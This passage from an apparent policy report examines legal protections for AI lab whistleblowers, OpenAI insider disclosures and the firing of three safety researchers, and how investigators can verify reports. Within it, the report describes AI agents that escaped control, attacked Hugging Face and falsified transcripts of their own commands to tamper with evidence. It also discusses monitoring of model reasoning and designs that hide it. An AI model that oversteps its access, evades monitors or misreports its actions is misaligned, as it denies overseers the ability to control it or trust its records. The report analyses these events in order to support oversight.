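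Even without a new law, the change of majority makes Congress more useful to a whistleblower, because incoming committee chairs will be able to issue subpoenas. Lau and colleagues list AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents among the subjects that Democrats and outside groups want investigated. The federal bill would protect a lab employee who helped such an inquiry. Until it passes, the employee has to work out which other law, if any, covers her.

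### Preemption

Under the US Constitution, valid federal law overrides state law. Congress can use this power, called preemption, to set a floor, which leaves states free to require more, or to stop states from regulating a subject at all. Suppose a federal law gave labs 30 days to report a safety incident and California law gave them 15. If the federal law were a floor, a lab in California would still have to report within 15 days. If Congress preempted state reporting rules altogether, the lab would have 30 days.

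Preemption can hurt a whistleblower by removing either her protection against retaliation or the rule she accuses the lab of breaking. The second is easier to miss. A federal AI statute might leave section 1102.5 alone, because that section applies to every industry, but displace SB 53's requirement that labs obey their own frameworks. The engineer would then keep her general right to report violations, but the approval script would no longer violate that requirement.

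Three federal proposals would affect the state laws in different ways.

**The Great American AI Act** is a 269-page discussion draft that Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released on 4 June 2026. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that it would preempt state laws on how companies build AI models for three years, or longer if Congress renewed the preemption. It would cover what developers do before deployment, when most of the conduct that insiders might report takes place. State rules on how people use AI would stay in force, as would general privacy, consumer protection and civil rights laws. Trahan's office told Saxena that the bill would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois.

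The draft has its own whistleblower protections, which Sayidali and colleagues rate below Grassley's. It might also override California's special whistleblower chapter. A lab could argue that the chapter regulates model building because it applies only to frontier developers, while an employee could answer that it governs how a company treats its staff. If the lab won, California employees would lose the state's protection for reporting catastrophic dangers that break no law, and might lose their anonymous channel. They would then have to rely on the federal protections.

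**The FRONTIER Act**, H.R. 9925, contains the safety rules that would replace the states' rules. Its sponsors introduced it on 23 July after splitting the larger draft into separate bills. Frontier companies would have to publish information about their models, write plans for managing severe risks, report safety incidents and undergo review by independent organizations. Protection for a California engineer who reported the approval script would then depend on whether the federal law also required companies to *follow* their plans. If it did, section 1102.5 could still protect her, because it covers violations of federal as well as state law. If the federal law only required companies to write plans, she would have less protection than she does now.

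Trahan has since been rewriting the bill. According to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues summarize, the new version would preempt only state AI laws that are less strict than its own rules, and would add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement. SB 53's stricter duties would stay in force, and lab employees across the country could report breaches of the new federal rules. Obernolte hasn't agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

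**A draft bill attributed to Anthropic** became public in autumn 2026. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, says the company had been circulating it privately. By his account, it would bar states from requiring AI companies to publish safety plans and tests, obtain independent evaluations or report incidents, which would undo most of what California, New York and Illinois have passed. The federal government could stop a training run only if the Commerce Secretary persuaded a court in Washington that the risk was imminent and that nothing less restrictive would work. Each order would expire after 45 days.

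Wiblin is a severe critic of the draft, but he concedes that Anthropic has had reason to fear giving the Trump administration wide discretion over it. The company has said it will rewrite the preemption language to let states set standards for evaluators and regulate kill switches. Neither change would restore a state's power to hold a lab to its published safety plan. Even if the draft left every state whistleblower law untouched, and an engineer reported that a lab had broken its plan, the state could no longer punish the lab for it under its AI law.

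The standard of proof would also matter to her, because an official who has to show a court that harm is imminent, and explain how and when it would happen, needs evidence that probably exists only inside the lab. The draft would therefore depend heavily on insiders, but it would also remove many of the state rules they could most easily cite.

Whistleblower groups anticipated such a bargain. In a December 2025 letter published by Transparency International U.S. (2025), a coalition supported Grassley's bill but insisted that Congress must never trade federal whistleblower protection for preemption. The coalition called preemption without federal standards "deregulation by another name". In the approval script example, a deal that passed Grassley's bill and abolished SB 53 would leave the engineer with better remedies but fewer violations to report, because the bill wouldn't protect a report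 of a broken promise by itself.

### New York and Illinois

In September 2026 New York's Attorney General called on AI workers to send tips through her confidential portal. A worker who responds would rely mainly on section 740 of the state's Labor Law, which covers every industry. It protects current and former employees and individual contractors who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. New York therefore already protects contractors who report some dangers that break no law, while California does not.

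An employee who goes straight to the portal could lose the protection of Section 740. Before reporting to a public body, she must normally make a good-faith effort to tell her employer and give it a reasonable chance to correct the problem. She can skip this if the danger is imminent and serious, or if she reasonably believes that a manager would destroy evidence or that a manager already knows and won't act. An engineer whose own manager had ordered the approval script could probably use the last exception. One who didn't know who wrote it would be safer raising it internally first and keeping a record of having done so.

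The RAISE Act will give New York employees more violations to report. Once it takes effect in January 2027, a lab that ignores the act's disclosure and reporting duties will be breaking state law. Reporting that breach would come under the first half of section 740, so the employee wouldn't have to show any danger.

Illinois takes a similar approach. Its frontier safety law, SB 315, imposes duties on labs and provides for outside audits. The state's general Whistleblower Act protects an employee who reports a violation of those duties to a government agency or a supervisor. Since January 2025, the act has also protected reports of a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety, although Sayidali and colleagues name only New York as a state whose law goes beyond reports of illegal conduct. The Illinois act requires a good-faith belief, a lower standard than New York's.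 It still does not cover truly independent contractors.

### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 requires member states to protect people who report breaches of certain EU laws. Article 87 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, adds the act to those laws, and the protection has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises the largest general-purpose models, opened an online tool in November 2025 where insiders can report anonymously and answer follow-up questions.

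The directive covers contractors, former staff and job applicants as well as employees. A worker may go directly to an authority without telling her employer, and if the company then dismisses her, it has to prove it had other reasons. She can also go to the press if the authority fails to act in time, or if she reasonably believes the public faces an imminent danger. Neither SB 53 nor Grassley's bill would protect her for going to the press.

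The directive also counts conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule as a breach. If an EU rule required a human to approve every run, a lab using the approval script could still argue that a human had approved the script. That defense would be weaker under the directive, because running the script with no human reading the requests defeats the rule's purpose.

Its main limit is that she has to be reporting a breach of EU law, not just a danger. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks and to report serious incidents. But the act exempts some research and testing done before a model reaches the market, and lawyers disagree about how far the act covers a model that a company uses only internally. An engineer in San Francisco can use the AI Office's tool, but if her employer fires her there, European employment law probably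 won't help her.

Britain has no frontier AI statute, so a worker there relies on the Employment Rights Act 1996. The act protects a worker who reasonably believes that her disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show one of several kinds of wrongdoing, including a breach of a legal obligation and a danger to the health or safety of any individual. The danger doesn't have to be illegal, but it does have to be likely, which British tribunals have read as probable rather than possible. A researcher who thinks a model has a 5% chance of escaping control may therefore fail the test, even if she considers that risk intolerable.

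Section 43J voids any term in an agreement between a worker and an employer to the extent that it would stop the worker from making a protected disclosure. Google DeepMind's lifetime clause therefore could not lawfully prevent a researcher from reporting a safety danger to the right body. But the section doesn't punish an employer for writing such a clause, so a company can keep the full wording in its contracts and leave staff to work out how much of it is void.

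She also has to choose the right body to report to. The act makes it easiest to report to the employer, a lawyer or a regulator on an official list. A worker who goes to a regulator must reasonably believe that her concern falls within the subjects listed for it. Britain has no single AI regulator, so a researcher worried about an unreleased model would have to decide whether her concern was, for example, a matter for the Health and Safety Executive, which mostly deals with workplace hazards. Going to a journalist is riskier, because protection then depends on whether the disclosure was reasonable in all the circumstances and, normally, on whether she had tried her employer or a regulator first.

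## What AI lab insiders have disclosed, and what followed

Most of the insiders who have publicly criticized a frontier lab worked at OpenAI, and many spoke before SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Those early critics had little legal protection, and there were few binding rules they could accuse a lab of breaking. Some insiders revealed things that outsiders couldn't have seen. Others warned that AI was dangerous or that their employer was careless, which may matter just as much to the public but gives an enforcement office less to investigate.

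### Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal

In April 2024 OpenAI fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported that it wasn't clear what the leaked information was. Aschenbrenner worked on the superalignment team, which studied how people could control AI systems more capable than themselves.

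He gave his side in June 2024, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said he had written a memo warning that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its research secrets, and had shown it to board members after a security incident. The company gave him a formal warning for doing so. It later accused him of leaking because he had sent a brainstorming document to three outside researchers, which The Free Press Journal reports he considered benign. By his account, OpenAI told him it was firing him over the document, instead of warning him, because of the memo. OpenAI denies that his security concerns led to his dismissal.

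The memo described a specific weakness to people who could fix it, although Aschenbrenner presents the weakness as a danger, not a breach of law. If OpenAI had fired him for the memo after January 2026, he might have had a claim under SB 53, provided he could show reasonable cause to believe that the weakness created a catastrophic danger or broke the company's published framework. The act would not have protected him for sending the brainstorming document to outside researchers, because they aren't among its permitted recipients. So if an employee raises a concern internally and also talks to outsiders, the act doesn't stop her employer from firing her for talking to them.

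### Resignations, letters and testimony

By mid-May 2024, eight people known for their concern about AI safety had recently left OpenAI, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. They included the two leaders of the superalignment team, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. Leike wrote publicly that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power, although OpenAI had promised the team 20% of the company's total.

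Only an insider could have known how much computing power the team received, so Leike's complaint was more useful than a general accusation of carelessness. But no law required OpenAI to keep its promise of computing power. Under SB 53, the promise would be binding only if OpenAI had put it in its framework. The day Leike published his criticism, OpenAI said it was closing the team and moving its members to other research groups. On 28 May the company announced a safety committee of directors, Altman and some staff. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, saw the committee as little more than public relations.

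Others gave more general reasons. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, said he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.

On 4 June 2024 he and 12 other current and former lab employees, mostly from OpenAI, published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that whistleblower laws focused on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They did not accuse a lab of breaking a particular rule. They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism over risks, to set up anonymous reporting channels, and not to punish people who went public after other channels had failed. NBC Los Angeles' *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr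 Madry* quotes their view that labs have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight".

Some employees told the press that OpenAI had squeezed the safety testing of GPT-4o into a single week. In July 2024 a group of senators asked Altman about the company's safety practices, citing its voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. The Decoder's *U.S. Senators demand details on OpenAI's safety practices and working conditions* (2024) reports that OpenAI then posted several statements, including some about its new safety committee and its revision of employment contracts.

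Lawyers also used the testing story in a lawsuit two years later. Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), filed for a man who says OpenAI's ambition nearly killed him, quotes an employee as admitting, "We basically failed at the process." No court has accepted the allegation, but an employee who talks to a reporter can evidently supply evidence for a lawsuit nobody has thought of yet.

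William Saunders, another former member of the superalignment team, testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 17 September 2024. He mostly warned about how soon AGI might arrive and how poorly prepared the labs were. But he also said that for long periods, weaknesses in OpenAI's systems would have let him or hundreds of other engineers get around access controls and steal its most advanced models. Testimony about a specific, hidden weakness is close to what an enforcement office needs, although he didn't accuse OpenAI of breaking a law. Congress has not passed a law in response, but Grassley's bill, introduced eight months later, would protect employees who report such a weakness.

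In April 2025 a group that included nine former OpenAI employees alleged a breach of legal duties and asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop OpenAI's plan to move control from its nonprofit to a for-profit company. Fortune reports that twelve former employees had raised a similar objection in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company less than two weeks earlier. In May, after talks with both attorneys general, OpenAI said the nonprofit would stay in control. The former employees added arguments and credibility to the case, which may have helped, but the case didn't depend on secret information. The plan was public, and the attorneys general already had the power to block it.

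### Warnings before and after the Hugging Face attack

Months before the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, two OpenAI employees told executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. OpenAI did not publish the warning. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter from members of Congress that gives this account, citing The New York Times. Constantin adds that OpenAI later ran new monitors on a replay of the incident, and they flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. This supports the employees' warning, since it suggests that better monitoring would have made a difference.

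Their warning may never have reached the board. SB 53 requires large developers to share reports from the anonymous internal channel with directors, but that requirement doesn't cover a warning an employee gives directly to an executive.

In July, after the attack became public, 1,386 employees of AI companies signed a letter calling for a slower pace of development. thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes one signatory's guess that the signers made up 8–10% of all frontier lab employees. If she is right, lab employees are much more willing to sign a public letter together than the record of individual disclosures suggests. But the letter asked the US government to act and didn't report any rule violations.

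Jacob Coxon also gave a general warning when he resigned from Anthropic in September. He said that some AI researchers believed their products had a meaningful chance of wiping out humanity. METR's published report on the Hugging Face attack had alarmed him, according to a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times. In his case, an outside investigation prompted an insider to speak, and the evidence concerned a rival company.

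His warning still had an effect. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI soon endorsed the idea of "pacing" frontier research, and on 12 September Altman promised to give outside evaluators more access. It is impossible to say how much Coxon contributed, because the Hugging Face attack and the July letter had already put pressure on both companies.

### The dismissal of Wang, Korbak and Balesni

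On 1 October 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. They had been arguing inside the company about how to keep its models' reasoning visible.

Since late 2024, OpenAI's reasoning models have worked through a problem in written steps, called a chain of thought, before answering. Researchers can read these steps for signs that a model is planning something it shouldn't. In 2025, before they joined OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak led a paper that urged labs to preserve researchers' ability to do this. By the summer of 2026, some lab employees were discussing new designs that would let models reason for longer while writing down less.

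Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the safety nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel with about two dozen members, including the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Balesni and some colleagues then wrote a similar proposal, which he says he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. He also says OpenAI authorized him to talk to Greenblatt about it, and that he removed company secrets before sending it to Greenblatt.

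Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. METR hired Greenblatt to help read the logs, and Korbak talked with him on OpenAI's internal Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Inside OpenAI, Korbak complained that METR wouldn't get enough access. Mia Glaese, the vice president responsible for research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders away from the company's intellectual property.

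On 1 September The Information reported that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI opened a leak investigation. Its security staff asked the three researchers, among others, to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of them had set their messages to Greenblatt to disappear. A week later OpenAI fired the three in separate, simultaneous meetings. Greenblatt denies being the source of any leak of confidential information to The Information.

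### The two accounts

The researchers published a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership on 8 October, and OpenAI responded the next day. The comparison below draws on Hindustan Times, OpenAI's statement in Financial Express, and KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*.

| Subject | The researchers | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the dismissals | They had raised safety concerns and worked with outside safety groups | They broke clear policies on sensitive information more than once |
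| Confidential information | They never shared any outside the company | They mishandled it, and not only in their work with an outside evaluation group |
| Signal | Disappearing messages are basic security practice in Silicon Valley | The company hadn't approved Signal, but its use was not the only reason |
| An executive's email | Wang opened a message by mistake, using access she had asked OpenAI to remove, and reported it | The access itself was not a problem |
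| Explanation | They received no written account of what they had mishandled | Employment matters are generally private |

The researchers say OpenAI gave each of them a different reason. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, and objected that "talking to METR was my job". In the same post, reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that he thinks the real reason was his months of warnings about losing the ability to monitor AI agents. Balesni says OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organizations. Wang says the company cited her access to the executive's email.

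OpenAI's account is harder to assess because it doesn't describe the most important part, a "significant breach of trust" that the company says it found beyond anything the researchers mentioned in their letter. A company may have good reasons not to publish details about former staff, particularly if they concern secret model designs. But OpenAI also says Wang's access was not a problem, which raises the question of what she did wrong, since she says access was the reason she was given.

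The researchers' account is also incomplete, because they know what OpenAI told them and what they remember doing, but not everything the investigators found. Some of their former colleagues' support is based on OpenAI's reputation. Girish Sastry, a former employee, wrote that the company had often given vague explanations and waited for people to forget, according to thezvi. That is a reason to ask OpenAI for evidence, but it doesn't show that these dismissals were unjust.

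In their letter, the researchers asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside safety auditors, preserve its ability to monitor its models, and let its researchers talk openly with other safety researchers. OpenAI said it strongly agreed.

### What has come out since

Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, had promised on 1 October to demand an explanation. "Looks like they're firing whistleblowers," he said, in a remark Common Dreams quoted in its headline. On 29 October he and 19 other House Democrats sent OpenAI 11 sets of questions and asked for answers by 13 November. They wanted to know what the researchers had shared and with whom, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a reply. The Democrats were then in the minority and couldn't force the company to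 answer.

None of the three appears to have filed a legal claim either. California sued OpenAI in November under unfair-competition and nuisance law, so the state isn't asking the court to decide whether the company retaliated against them.

One of their fears was that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to withdraw from its work with METR. That has not happened so far, and Inc. Russia lists METR among the organizations in OpenAI's new pilot for outside researchers. METR has also hired Greenblatt.

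### The case under SB 53

Korbak and Balesni have a strong argument that they were covered employees, since both helped investigate agents that had escaped OpenAI's control. The definition of a covered employee concerns the *risk* of critical safety incidents, so their argument could hold even if OpenAI showed that the Hugging Face attack wasn't such an incident because it injured nobody. Wang's position is less clear because, although she worked on safety, public accounts cover her campaign for slower development more than her duties. Any of them who received SB 53's annual written notice of employees' rights from OpenAI would have a stronger case.

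It is harder to show that they made a protected disclosure. Their public statements don't accuse OpenAI of breaking SB 53, any other law or its own safety framework, so they would probably have to rely on the provision about catastrophic danger. The act lists loss of control over a model among those dangers, and Balesni's public estimate of a more than 10% chance that AI kills all humans would meet the required scale.

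But the act also requires a specific and substantial danger arising from the developer's own activities. Balesni's estimate covers the whole industry, and a proposal that all companies avoid certain designs sounds more like policy advice than a report of danger. It would be much closer to a protected disclosure if he told an executive that OpenAI was about to give agents a design that would hide their plans, weeks after similar agents had attacked another company. The internal messages could settle the question, but they are not public.

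OpenAI's executives count as permitted recipients if they had authority over the researchers, and a board member plausibly counts too. Posting in a Slack channel that includes the chief scientist might also qualify, though OpenAI could say he was only one of two dozen readers.

METR and Redwood are not on SB 53's list of permitted recipients. The act protects disclosures to a colleague with authority to investigate a problem, but that colleague must be another covered employee. METR was investigating with OpenAI's agreement, but its staff don't work for OpenAI. California's older whistleblower law protects information given to a public body conducting an investigation, and METR is a private nonprofit. Permission from OpenAI would help Korbak and Balesni show that they hadn't broken company policy, but it wouldn't make METR a permitted recipient under SB 53.

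If OpenAI fired Korbak only because of how he communicated with METR, which he says is the reason it gave him, SB 53 probably doesn't protect him, even if the dismissal was unfair. He would have a better claim if he is right that the real reason was the concerns he raised internally.

A court would first ask whether a protected disclosure contributed to each dismissal. The researchers could point to the timing and the lack of written reasons. OpenAI could reply that it had let them argue openly for months, and that it investigated them because of The Information's article about Astra.

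If the researchers proved that a protected disclosure had contributed to their firing, OpenAI would have to show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway. It could hardly do that without producing the evidence it now keeps private. The researchers' lawyers would probably ask what happened to the other employees security staff questioned. OpenAI's explanation would look weaker if it kept some who had also used disappearing messages but never campaigned about safety, and stronger if it has fired people for similar conduct even though they had raised no concerns.

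### Whether the dismissals frightened colleagues

Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues are afraid to raise safety concerns or "to talk to third parties now." Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* quotes the three as saying that employees no longer know where they stand. Pamela Mishkin, who used to work at OpenAI, also expects the dismissals to discourage dissent, according to thezvi.

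These statements are plausible, but they come from the people OpenAI dismissed and from former staff. Nobody has published a survey of current employees or figures on the use of OpenAI's internal reporting channel before and after 1 October. thezvi notes that current staff haven't commented. They may be afraid, but they may also know more about the case or be following ordinary advice not to discuss a personnel matter.

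Employees have kept talking to journalists. In November, more than two dozen sources described problems with unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic for the Mills article mentioned earlier. The dismissals may have changed how people disclose more than whether they do. An employee who talks anonymously to a reporter may avoid the record with her employer that she would leave by talking to METR under her own name. If staff conclude that leaking is safer than approved contact with an evaluator, the company loses some control over its secrets, and the evaluator loses a source who could have explained the logs.

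OpenAI could reduce the damage without revealing why it fired anyone. The researchers asked it to set out how staff may work with outside safety organizations, and Korbak wants all labs to write such rules. An employee would then know, for example, whether she may use Signal and who has to approve a document before she sends it. Clear rules would also make it easier to tell whether a future firing was for a real security breach or whether the breach was a pretext.

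If one of the three sued under SB 53, a judge would have to weigh the effect on colleagues before deciding whether to grant a temporary injunction.

### How many disclosed a hidden breach

The table classifies the main public cases, including the dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements. "Hidden conduct" means something specific the company did or failed to do that outsiders couldn't easily have discovered.

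| Disclosure | Main recipient | Hidden conduct | Rule allegedly broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner's memo | OpenAI's board | Weak security | None known |
| Leike's resignation | The public | Too little computing power for a safety team | A public promise |
| GPT-4o testing, 2024 | The press | One week of safety testing | Voluntary commitments |
| OpenAI's exit agreements, 2024 | The press and the SEC | Contracts that discouraged criticism | Securities rules |
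| "Right to Warn" letter | The public | None | None |
| Saunders's testimony | The Senate | Models that engineers could have stolen | None |
| Former staff's letter, 2025 | Two attorneys general | None, because the plan was public | The nonprofit's legal duties |
| Warning about monitoring, 2026 | OpenAI executives | Poor monitoring of new models | None known |
| Letter on pacing, 2026 | The US government | None | None |
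| Coxon's resignation | The public | None | None |
| Wang, Korbak and Balesni | OpenAI's leaders | Unclear, because they warned mainly about possible designs | None publicly |

Six of the 11 disclosures revealed specific hidden conduct. Only one of the six, about the exit agreements, alleged a breach of a binding rule, and that rule governed contracts. None involved anything like a lab using a script to approve training runs after legally promising that a human would approve them.

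That doesn't show that employees would fail to report such a breach. Until January 2026 the United States had almost no binding rules on AI work inside labs, so employees had little to report. The table also leaves out any confidential reports to the Attorney General, who doesn't have to publish figures until 2027, and the press may never cover an employee who follows SB 53's procedure and keeps her job.

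In the most specific public accusation under SB 53 so far, an outside watchdog group claimed in February 2026 that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards its framework required. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that the safeguards applied only to models capable of long-range autonomy, which this one lacked. The company had no definitive way to measure that ability, so it relied on substitute tests and the judgment of internal experts. Although outsiders could find the disputed promise in published documents, only an insider could say whether the experts had really agreed.

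### Pressure, publicity and enforcement

Some people see insiders as a substitute for missing regulation. Shaunna Thomas, who runs the political group Guardrails Alliance, told Common Dreams that without clear rules, insiders are "a crucial factor in keeping the rest of us safe". Some evidence supports this view. OpenAI stopped using its restrictive exit terms soon after Vox published them. SB 53 now protects some reports of dangers that break no law, which partly closes a gap the "Right to Warn" signatories had identified the year before. OpenAI publicly accepted every recommendation in the letter from the researchers it had just fired.

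The easiest changes to confirm are those people can see for themselves. Anyone who leaves OpenAI can check whether the exit papers still put their equity at risk, but almost nobody outside the company could check whether the superalignment team received the computing power it was promised, and OpenAI closed the team. A promise to preserve the ability to monitor future models will be just as hard to check, so OpenAI's agreement with the researchers is worth little until someone outside the company can test it.

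Staff pressure can also work against oversight, as it did in the most powerful collective action by lab employees so far. In November 2023, OpenAI's board, which was supposed to supervise Altman, removed him as chief executive after accusing him of a lack of candor. 95% of the staff signed a letter demanding that the directors resign and reinstate him, and he was back within days. Leike, Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner appear not to have signed, according to Transformer.

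None of the 11 disclosures has led to a publicly known penalty against a lab. California sued OpenAI after its agents attacked another company, but the state did not need a whistleblower to learn of the attack.

General warnings may still help the state's case. In the complaint, the Attorney General of California quotes current and former OpenAI employees on the risk of a catastrophic loss of control. Their statements don't prove that OpenAI broke a rule, but the state also has to show that the danger was foreseeable, and a company can't easily deny that when its own staff had warned about it. OpenAI disputes the claims. In a statement quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), its spokesperson said that the suit appears to single out one company over a problem every major lab has identified.

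The two employees who warned executives about monitoring may also have had grounds to go to the Attorney General. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight. If OpenAI had already given those assurances when the employees spoke to executives, the employees had reason to think it was misleading the public and could have reported a suspected violation of law, with legal protection, months before the attack. As far as is publicly known, they told only executives. The state opened its investigation in September.

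## From a report to proof: investigators, records and outside auditors

If the two OpenAI employees had taken their warning about monitoring to the Attorney General, his office would still have had to find out whether they were right, because an honest employee can be mistaken. For example, an engineer who finds a script that approves every training run may have found a test version, or may not know that a colleague reviews the same runs in another system.

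How seriously an investigator should take a single report depends on how many labs break the rules and how often employees report labs that don't. Suppose 2% of labs are in breach in a given year, and employees report 60% of those labs and 10% of the compliant ones. Among 1,000 hypothetical labs, 20 would be in breach and 12 of those would be reported, along with 98 of the 980 compliant labs. Only 12 of the 110 reports, or about 11%, would concern a real breach.

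That is enough to justify an investigation but not a penalty, since in an ordinary civil case the state has to show that a breach is more likely than not. Suppose the investigator also checks the lab's logs, and such checks turn up something suspicious at 80% of labs in breach and 5% of compliant ones.

| Evidence | Labs in breach that fit it | Compliant labs that fit it | Chance of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
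| One report | 12 | 98 | 11% |
| Two independent reports | 7.2 | 9.8 | 42% |
| One report and a suspicious log | 9.6 | 4.9 | 66% |
| One report and a clean log | 2.4 | 93.1 | 2.5% |

The second source helps this much only if it is independent of the first. If another engineer is repeating what the first one told her, the chance stays near 11%. Likewise, a log the lab has had time to edit is weak evidence of innocence.

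All these inputs are invented, and the share of labs in breach matters most. If it were 20% instead of 2%, a single report would mean a 60% chance of a breach. If the share stayed at 2% but rewards raised the reporting rate from 60% to 80% at labs in breach and from 10% to 30% at compliant labs, the state would hear about more breaches, but a single report would mean only a 5% chance of a breach. A reward program therefore needs investigators who can check reports quickly.

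### Talking to the employee safely

An investigator who receives the engineer's report will want to ask her which runs the script approved, where the lab keeps the log and who else has seen it. If she answers on a lab-issued laptop, the lab may be able to read the conversation.

Baker and colleagues address a harsher version of this problem in an appendix to their paper on verifying international agreements. The usual tools for private communication online, such as the anonymity network Tor, protect a message as it crosses the internet, but they don't help someone whose computer is already compromised or who is on camera while typing. For employees under that kind of surveillance, Baker and colleagues propose regular visits to a building secured by the inspectors, perhaps an office near the company's own. The company would have to send many relevant employees, each for the same length of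 time, so that a visit would not mark anyone as a whistleblower.

Baker and colleagues count 287 people whom OpenAI credited as contributors to GPT-4, excluding Microsoft staff. One inspector could interview each of them for half an hour in under four working weeks. If the company withheld someone because of what they knew, or sent an impostor, the other interviewees could tell the inspector.

The visits would also let employees check what their employer has told the inspectors. The company would load its claims onto a computer, and an employee would read those about her own work. A representative of each side would supervise without being able to see the screen. The inspector would extract a short digital fingerprint of the claims, without reading them, to confirm that they matched what the company had declared elsewhere. The employee could then tell the inspector in private whether the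 claims were true.

SB 53 has no such procedure, though one would let engineers check the confidential summaries that their lab sends the state about internal use.

Baker and colleagues wrote with rival governments in mind, and their working paper has not been peer reviewed. The scheme depends on the company's cooperation, and may still fail if only a few loyal people know the secret. It could also become a way to extract trade secrets, so Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides agree in advance on what an inspector may ask. Employees can then tell the company if an inspector presses for more.

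### Getting the records

California's authorities have limited powers over dangers that break no law, but the Attorney General can subpoena records when he suspects a violation. The dispute over OpenAI's response to his subpoena shows that a subpoena may not produce the facts quickly. An insider can help investigators ask for specific records. A lab can answer a request for "records on the supervision of agents" with thousands of pages of policy, but it is harder to evade a request for the approval log of one cluster between 1 and 31 March.

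Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors respond to ambiguous evidence in steps, first asking for clarification, then investigating the suspicious activity more closely, and using more intrusive methods if doubts remain. In extreme cases, inspectors could demand that the company switch off some of its chips. If the chance of a breach is 11%, asking for clarification seems proportionate. But the lab would also learn from the question which records to worry about, and possibly who had complained. A domestic investigator should therefore require the lab to preserve a broad set of records before asking about any of them. SB 53's five-year retention period covers safety frameworks but not training logs.

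AI agents, as well as the lab's managers, may be able to alter the records. In the attack on Hugging Face, AI agents tried to tamper with evidence of their own conduct. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 7% of the agent transcripts it examined contained falsified steps, in which an agent appeared to run one command but had substituted another. The falsifications it found were small and easy to spot. METR thought it unlikely that agents had also changed the record of their messages to each other, but could not rule this out because the agents already had administrator access to the relevant cluster when OpenAI copied the messages on 20 July.

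An investigator looking into the approval script should therefore ask which systems could write to the log. If the agent that requested the runs could also edit the approvals, even an honest lab might not be able to prove who approved what. A copy of the log that neither the agents nor their managers can change would settle many such disputes.

### What METR could establish at OpenAI

METR's investigation is the best public example of outsiders examining a lab's internal records after an incident. Two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI in July and August 2026. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers and received about 1,300 transcripts containing the agents' reasoning.

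METR's investigators could not search OpenAI's systems and had to ask for data. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR pointed out that this left gaps, so OpenAI invited the team back and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of them duplicates, chosen by a simpler and broader search. The extra material changed METR's understanding considerably. METR had thought that "PHASEONE", a word that appeared throughout the messages, referred to a stage of the agents' project. On the third visit, it learned that PHASEONE was an agent's name.

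So a cooperative lab corrected an incomplete data set because outsiders noticed the problem. An uncooperative lab could have stopped after the first 285 transcripts, and a report based on them might have looked complete.

The records were also difficult to read because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. METR had AI agents do most of the reading, using about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack, although about 95% of the attacking agents used the unreleased research model. METR caught errors in the analysis and suspected that the agents were too charitable to the conduct they reviewed. It found no deliberate deception but was not confident that it would have noticed any.

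California would need a better arrangement if it were suing an AI company, because it could hardly rely on that company for the model, the computing credits and permission to use them at high speed. It would need another developer's model and people who could check that model's conclusions against the original logs.

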